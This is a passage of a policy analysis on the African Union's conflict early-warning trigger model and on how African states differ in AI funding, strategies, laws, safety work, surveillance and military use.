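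ISS does not apply this conclusion to AI, but some invented numbers show how it would apply. If the AU predicts 60% of coming crises and the PSC acts in time on 10% of those warnings, the PSC acts in time on 6% of crises. Using AI to predict 90% of crises would raise that share to 9%, and even perfect prediction would raise it only to 10%. If the AU instead kept its old methods and the PSC acted in time on 20% of warnings, the share would rise to 12%.

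This reasoning has two problems. First, the four examples come from the APRM's own chief executive, and ISS doesn't report how many of the APRM's warnings proved wrong, so its analysis may be less accurate than they suggest. Second, the Tigray warning came nine years before the war, which made it hard to justify sending mediators. An AI system that could predict conflict in a specific district within six weeks might make the PSC more likely to act, so better detection could also lead to better action, although many false alarms would make the PSC less likely to act.

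The AU has since begun to work on the missing link. Members of its Peace and Security Council (PSC) first asked for a trigger mechanism at a retreat in October 2018, according to Amani Africa's *Briefing on enhancing AU Continental Early Warning System (CEWS) and early action*. In February 2026 the Assembly wanted a guideline with triggers, thresholds and timelines for a response, according to Amani Africa's *Coordination between AUCTC-APRM-CISSA-AFRIPOL on Continental Early Warning Systems* (2026). On 24 August 2026 the PSC validated a "Trigger Model" and the prototype of a risk-mapping tool, in a communiqué that does not mention AI. Both still need more work, and the PSC wants to see them again before their launch.

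This makes the criticism in issue 184 partly out of date, but ISS had meanwhile identified a different problem. *Two key priorities for the AU's Luanda summit*, published before the AU's extraordinary summit on conflict prevention at the end of August, argues that the AU has enough mechanisms but lacks member states willing to back them. *The AU's Luanda summit mustn't be another talk shop on peace* makes the same argument and recounts earlier summits that produced declarations more often than results. If that is right, a trigger will help only if governments let it work.

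The August communiqué gives some support to this gloomier view. The AU Peace and Security Council insisted that the new tools must not become an "external monitoring or punitive instrument" and asked the Commission to uphold the sovereignty of states. Six days later, the Luanda summit adopted an action plan that favours early warning and prevention. Yire (2026) reports in *African Union Extraordinary Summit* that Ghana's president, John Mahama, endorsed the Trigger Model there and asked for predictable African funding. The communiqué sets no rule for the hardest case, in which a country crosses a threshold and its government objects to any discussion of the matter.

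## How far do African states diverge on AI?

African governments say they want similar things from AI, but their means of achieving them differ widely. Four countries attract most of the start-up funding, about a third of states have a national AI strategy, and few have laws specific to AI. Governments also have conflicting interests in surveillance, drones and foreign suppliers. These conflicts will probably be harder to resolve than the gaps in funding or policy.

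### Money, computers and skills

Over 83% of the funding for African AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025 went to Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt. Lerato Mataboge, the African Union's infrastructure commissioner, gave this figure at the May 2025 dialogue that ISS co-hosted. The AU doesn't name the dataset behind it, and one large deal can distort a single quarter. Still, these countries have about 30% of Africa's people and 40% of its economic output, so their size explains only part of the concentration.

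Computing follows a similar pattern. *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape* (Munga and Quansah, 2025) reports that Morocco and South Africa have the continent's most advanced supercomputers. It also describes a plan by the African company Cassava Technologies to spend up to $720 million on AI infrastructure with the American chipmaker Nvidia. The infrastructure would serve Morocco and the four start-up leaders, Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa.

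A few governments are building their own language models. Egypt already uses Karnak, an Arabic model, to process government documents, and Nigeria is developing Atlas for its three main languages and Nigerian-accented English. Both examples come from *AI governance in Africa*, a study by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The OECD doubts that most African states could rely only on building models or only on buying them.

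Skills are harder to compare between countries because the usual figure, that Africa has 3% of the world's AI specialists, covers the whole continent. Togo planned to train 50,000 people a year in AI skills from 2025, which is a lot for a country of under 10 million. But a short course isn't enough to make someone an AI engineer, and many of the engineers trained in Africa move abroad.

### How many states have a strategy or a law?

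About 18 of the AU's 55 members have adopted a national AI strategy or policy. The OECD list, which runs to April 2026, has 17 countries, not counting a duplicate entry for Zimbabwe. It omits Namibia, which published a strategy in early 2025, according to Munga and Quansah. Adding Namibia makes 18, but the total could be 17 because the list puts Lesotho under both "adopted" and "under development".

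| First adopted | States |
|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | Mauritius, Egypt, Rwanda, Tunisia |
| 2023 | Benin, Ghana, Senegal, Zimbabwe |
| 2024 | Algeria, Ethiopia, Mauritania, Zambia |
| 2025 | Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Libya, Namibia, Nigeria, possibly Lesotho |
| In preparation | Gabon, South Africa, Tanzania, Togo, Uganda |

The total may have risen since April. Gabon was still reviewing its draft at the end of November (Whitehead, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*, 2026). Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a second document that month, a charter of ethical principles (Whitehead, *Zimbabwe’s Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*, 2026).

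PSC members are little more likely to have a national AI strategy than African states as a whole. Six of the 15 current members, including Lesotho, appear among the adopters. So when the PSC asked member states in April 2026 to write national strategies, most of its own members had not done so. Morocco, which chaired the PSC's 2025 session on AI, has a supercomputer but isn't on the OECD list either, so whether a state has a strategy is a poor guide to its capacity.

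Far fewer states have gone beyond strategies. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes stand-alone AI legislation in Africa as at an early stage. Data protection laws are much more common. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) reports that about 39 of 54 countries have one. If both counts are right, at least 21 states have a data protection law but no AI strategy, and at most 15 have neither.

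The lack of AI laws may matter less than it seems. The OECD argues that where regulators are weak, enforcing existing data and consumer protection laws may work better than creating new institutions. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) lists data protection laws in all four start-up leaders, so each has at least one existing law to enforce.

The strategies are fairly alike. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a comparison of African AI policies, found the same hope of economic transformation in every country it examined, but uneven attention to safety. Governments with similar hopes can still compete. Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub, and Ethiopia its centre of excellence.

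Regional blocs may bring the rules closer together. East African Community ministers have a draft common strategy to consider, according to *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026). In July six French-speaking West African countries adopted a shared framework, although an advocacy organisation, Niyel, led that initiative (Whitehead, *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework*, 2026). The EU's AI and data protection laws, which apply to some organisations outside Europe, also influence the rules, according to *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa* by Okolo, Abiero and Musoni.

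### What happened in South Africa?

In its late-2024 article on South Africa, the Institute for Security Studies (ISS) wanted local AI regulation "urgently", with a focus on human security, meaning the safety of people rather than of the state. ISS worried that imported AI would reinforce inequalities of race and class, and that disinformation would distort elections. It also wanted the government to disclose what data it collects, as a check on executive overreach. Its 2026 infrastructure article doesn't raise that concern. The 2024 article doesn't propose a particular law or regulator.

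South Africa still has no final AI policy. It published a draft for comment on 10 April 2026, and News24 journalists soon found that it cited academic journals that did not exist. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft on 26 April, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Ten days earlier, the PSC, of which South Africa is a member, had asked states to speed up work on their strategies. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) attributes the false references to AI hallucination, in which a model makes up plausible facts.

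South Africa's new draft AI policy should reach the cabinet by March 2027 and open for public comment only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. A final policy therefore looks unlikely before mid-2027, about two and a half years after ISS called the matter urgent. South Africa is also missing from the World Bank's map of economies with an AI strategy, as Whitehead reported in *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map* (2026). The country does have a data protection act, which ISS says covers many of the privacy questions.

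### How many states work on AI safety?

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, found concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 African states measured (26.8%). They used the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 138 countries and draws on evidence from November 2021 to November 2023. A country counted if the index had evidence of a government framework, a government action or work by non-state actors.

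This is a low standard. Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three, and part of its evidence was a digital masterplan that called for a future plan on AI safety. A country could also qualify through the work of a university or charity, with no help from its government. The 26.8% therefore probably overstates what governments were doing at the time.

The figure is old, though. Ten of the 18 national strategies date from 2024 or later, and the index also missed South Africa's 2024 policy framework. A new count would probably find more countries active, if only because more of them now have a document that mentions safety. But when Segun and colleagues wrote, no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute to test AI models, and Kenya was the only African country in the international network of such institutes.

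### Suppliers, surveillance and drones

African governments depend on different foreign companies. Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya in 2024, while Tunisia's El-Khawarizmi computing centre works with China's Huawei on cloud infrastructure. An AU rule against either American or Chinese suppliers would therefore affect the two countries unequally, and neither government has an obvious reason to accept a rule that excludes its own partner.

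Surveillance is a more sensitive subject, because some governments benefit from practices that an AI law might restrict. According to Segun and colleagues, Ugandan police said facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. Activists fear the police will use the cameras against the opposition.

Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, accuse the governments of Kenya and Ethiopia of using AI for propaganda. During Kenya's tax protests in 2024, networks of new accounts spread pro-government hashtags and AI-generated images. They attribute this to the state, but their details are better evidence of coordination than of who ordered it. In Ethiopia, a former state minister posted an AI-generated video urging the country to acquire Eritrea's port of Assab. ISS gives a similar example from Rwanda, where people have used AI to attack critics of the government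 and drown out dissent online. All three countries have national AI strategies, which evidently haven't prevented these uses.

Military interests differ too. Ethiopia and Mali have used Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones against rebels, and both sides in Sudan's war use drones against each other and against civilians. Tombe and Kilungu class the TB2 as semi-autonomous, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons might not affect it, but stricter rules on AI in targeting could. Kenya and about 60 other states have endorsed a non-binding international call for responsible military AI. African governments mostly discuss autonomous weapons in private, so it is hard to tell how far apart their positions are.

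### Would a common position hold?

In issue 185 of the PSC Report, the Institute for Security Studies argues that African common positions hold best on symbolic and governance issues and weaken when regime security, geopolitical alignment or material interests are at stake. Its main example of success is the 2005 Ezulwini Consensus, in which African states agreed on how to reform the UN Security Council. It also cites failures to hold a common position, including on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, relations with China and the United States, and disputes over the Nile.

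The article is about foreign policy in general and never mentions AI, so ISS doesn't itself apply the pattern to AI. If the pattern holds, African states should find it easy to agree on more African seats in global AI bodies and better support for African languages, but hard to agree on police surveillance (regime security), whether to use Chinese or American suppliers (alignment) and where to locate data centres (material interests). The planned Common African Position on AI would then be firm on representation but vague about how governments use AI at home.

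ISS also notes that the PSC has often expressed concern about foreign military bases but has no authority to stop a member from hosting one. It presumably couldn't stop a member from hosting a foreign company's data centre either.

Some evidence counts against this gloomy reading. ISS lists climate finance and the purchase of Covid-19 vaccines among the areas where African states coordinated, and both involved a lot of money. In both cases, they were bargaining with outsiders for something they all wanted. A joint bid for cheaper chips or cloud computing would be similar, and could succeed even if the same governments could never agree on facial recognition.

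ISS thinks a common foreign policy depends above all on whether "anchor" states will align their national interests with continental priorities. It names Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt, Morocco and Kenya, which are also the five countries in Cassava's investment plan. These states could contribute the most to a shared African programme on AI, though they need it least.

### What did 49 countries agree to in Kigali?

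The best evidence of unity is the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, from a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, on 3 and 4 April 2025. Forty-nine African countries and the AU endorsed it. According to Munga and Quansah, it contains commitments in seven areas: talent, data, infrastructure, markets, investment, governance and cooperation between institutions. It also announced an Africa AI Council and a $60 billion Africa AI Fund.

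This broad support suggests that few African governments object to the general direction. But endorsing a summit declaration does not bind a state as ratifying a treaty does. The Malabo Convention needed only 15 ratifications and still took nine years to enter into force. If the count of 18 states with adopted AI strategies is right, at least 31 of the 49 endorsers lack one.

The declaration also committed governments to little on the subjects that divide them. Segun and colleagues found little in it about AI safety. Governments had a reason to sign because they might receive money from the fund, but five months later Munga and Quansah were still waiting for details of how it would work. This fits what ISS says about common positions but only weakly supports it, because almost any theory would predict that governments will sign a non-binding text with a large fund attached.

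The declaration could still matter if it leads governments to do something harder, such as paying into the fund or accepting the council's advice when it conflicts with a supplier's wishes. At a ministerial discussion during the summit, participants wanted national policies to align with the Continental AI Strategy but warned against "copy-pasting". One said that each nation "must chart its own AI destiny while contributing to a collective vision", which a government could quote in support of almost any policy.
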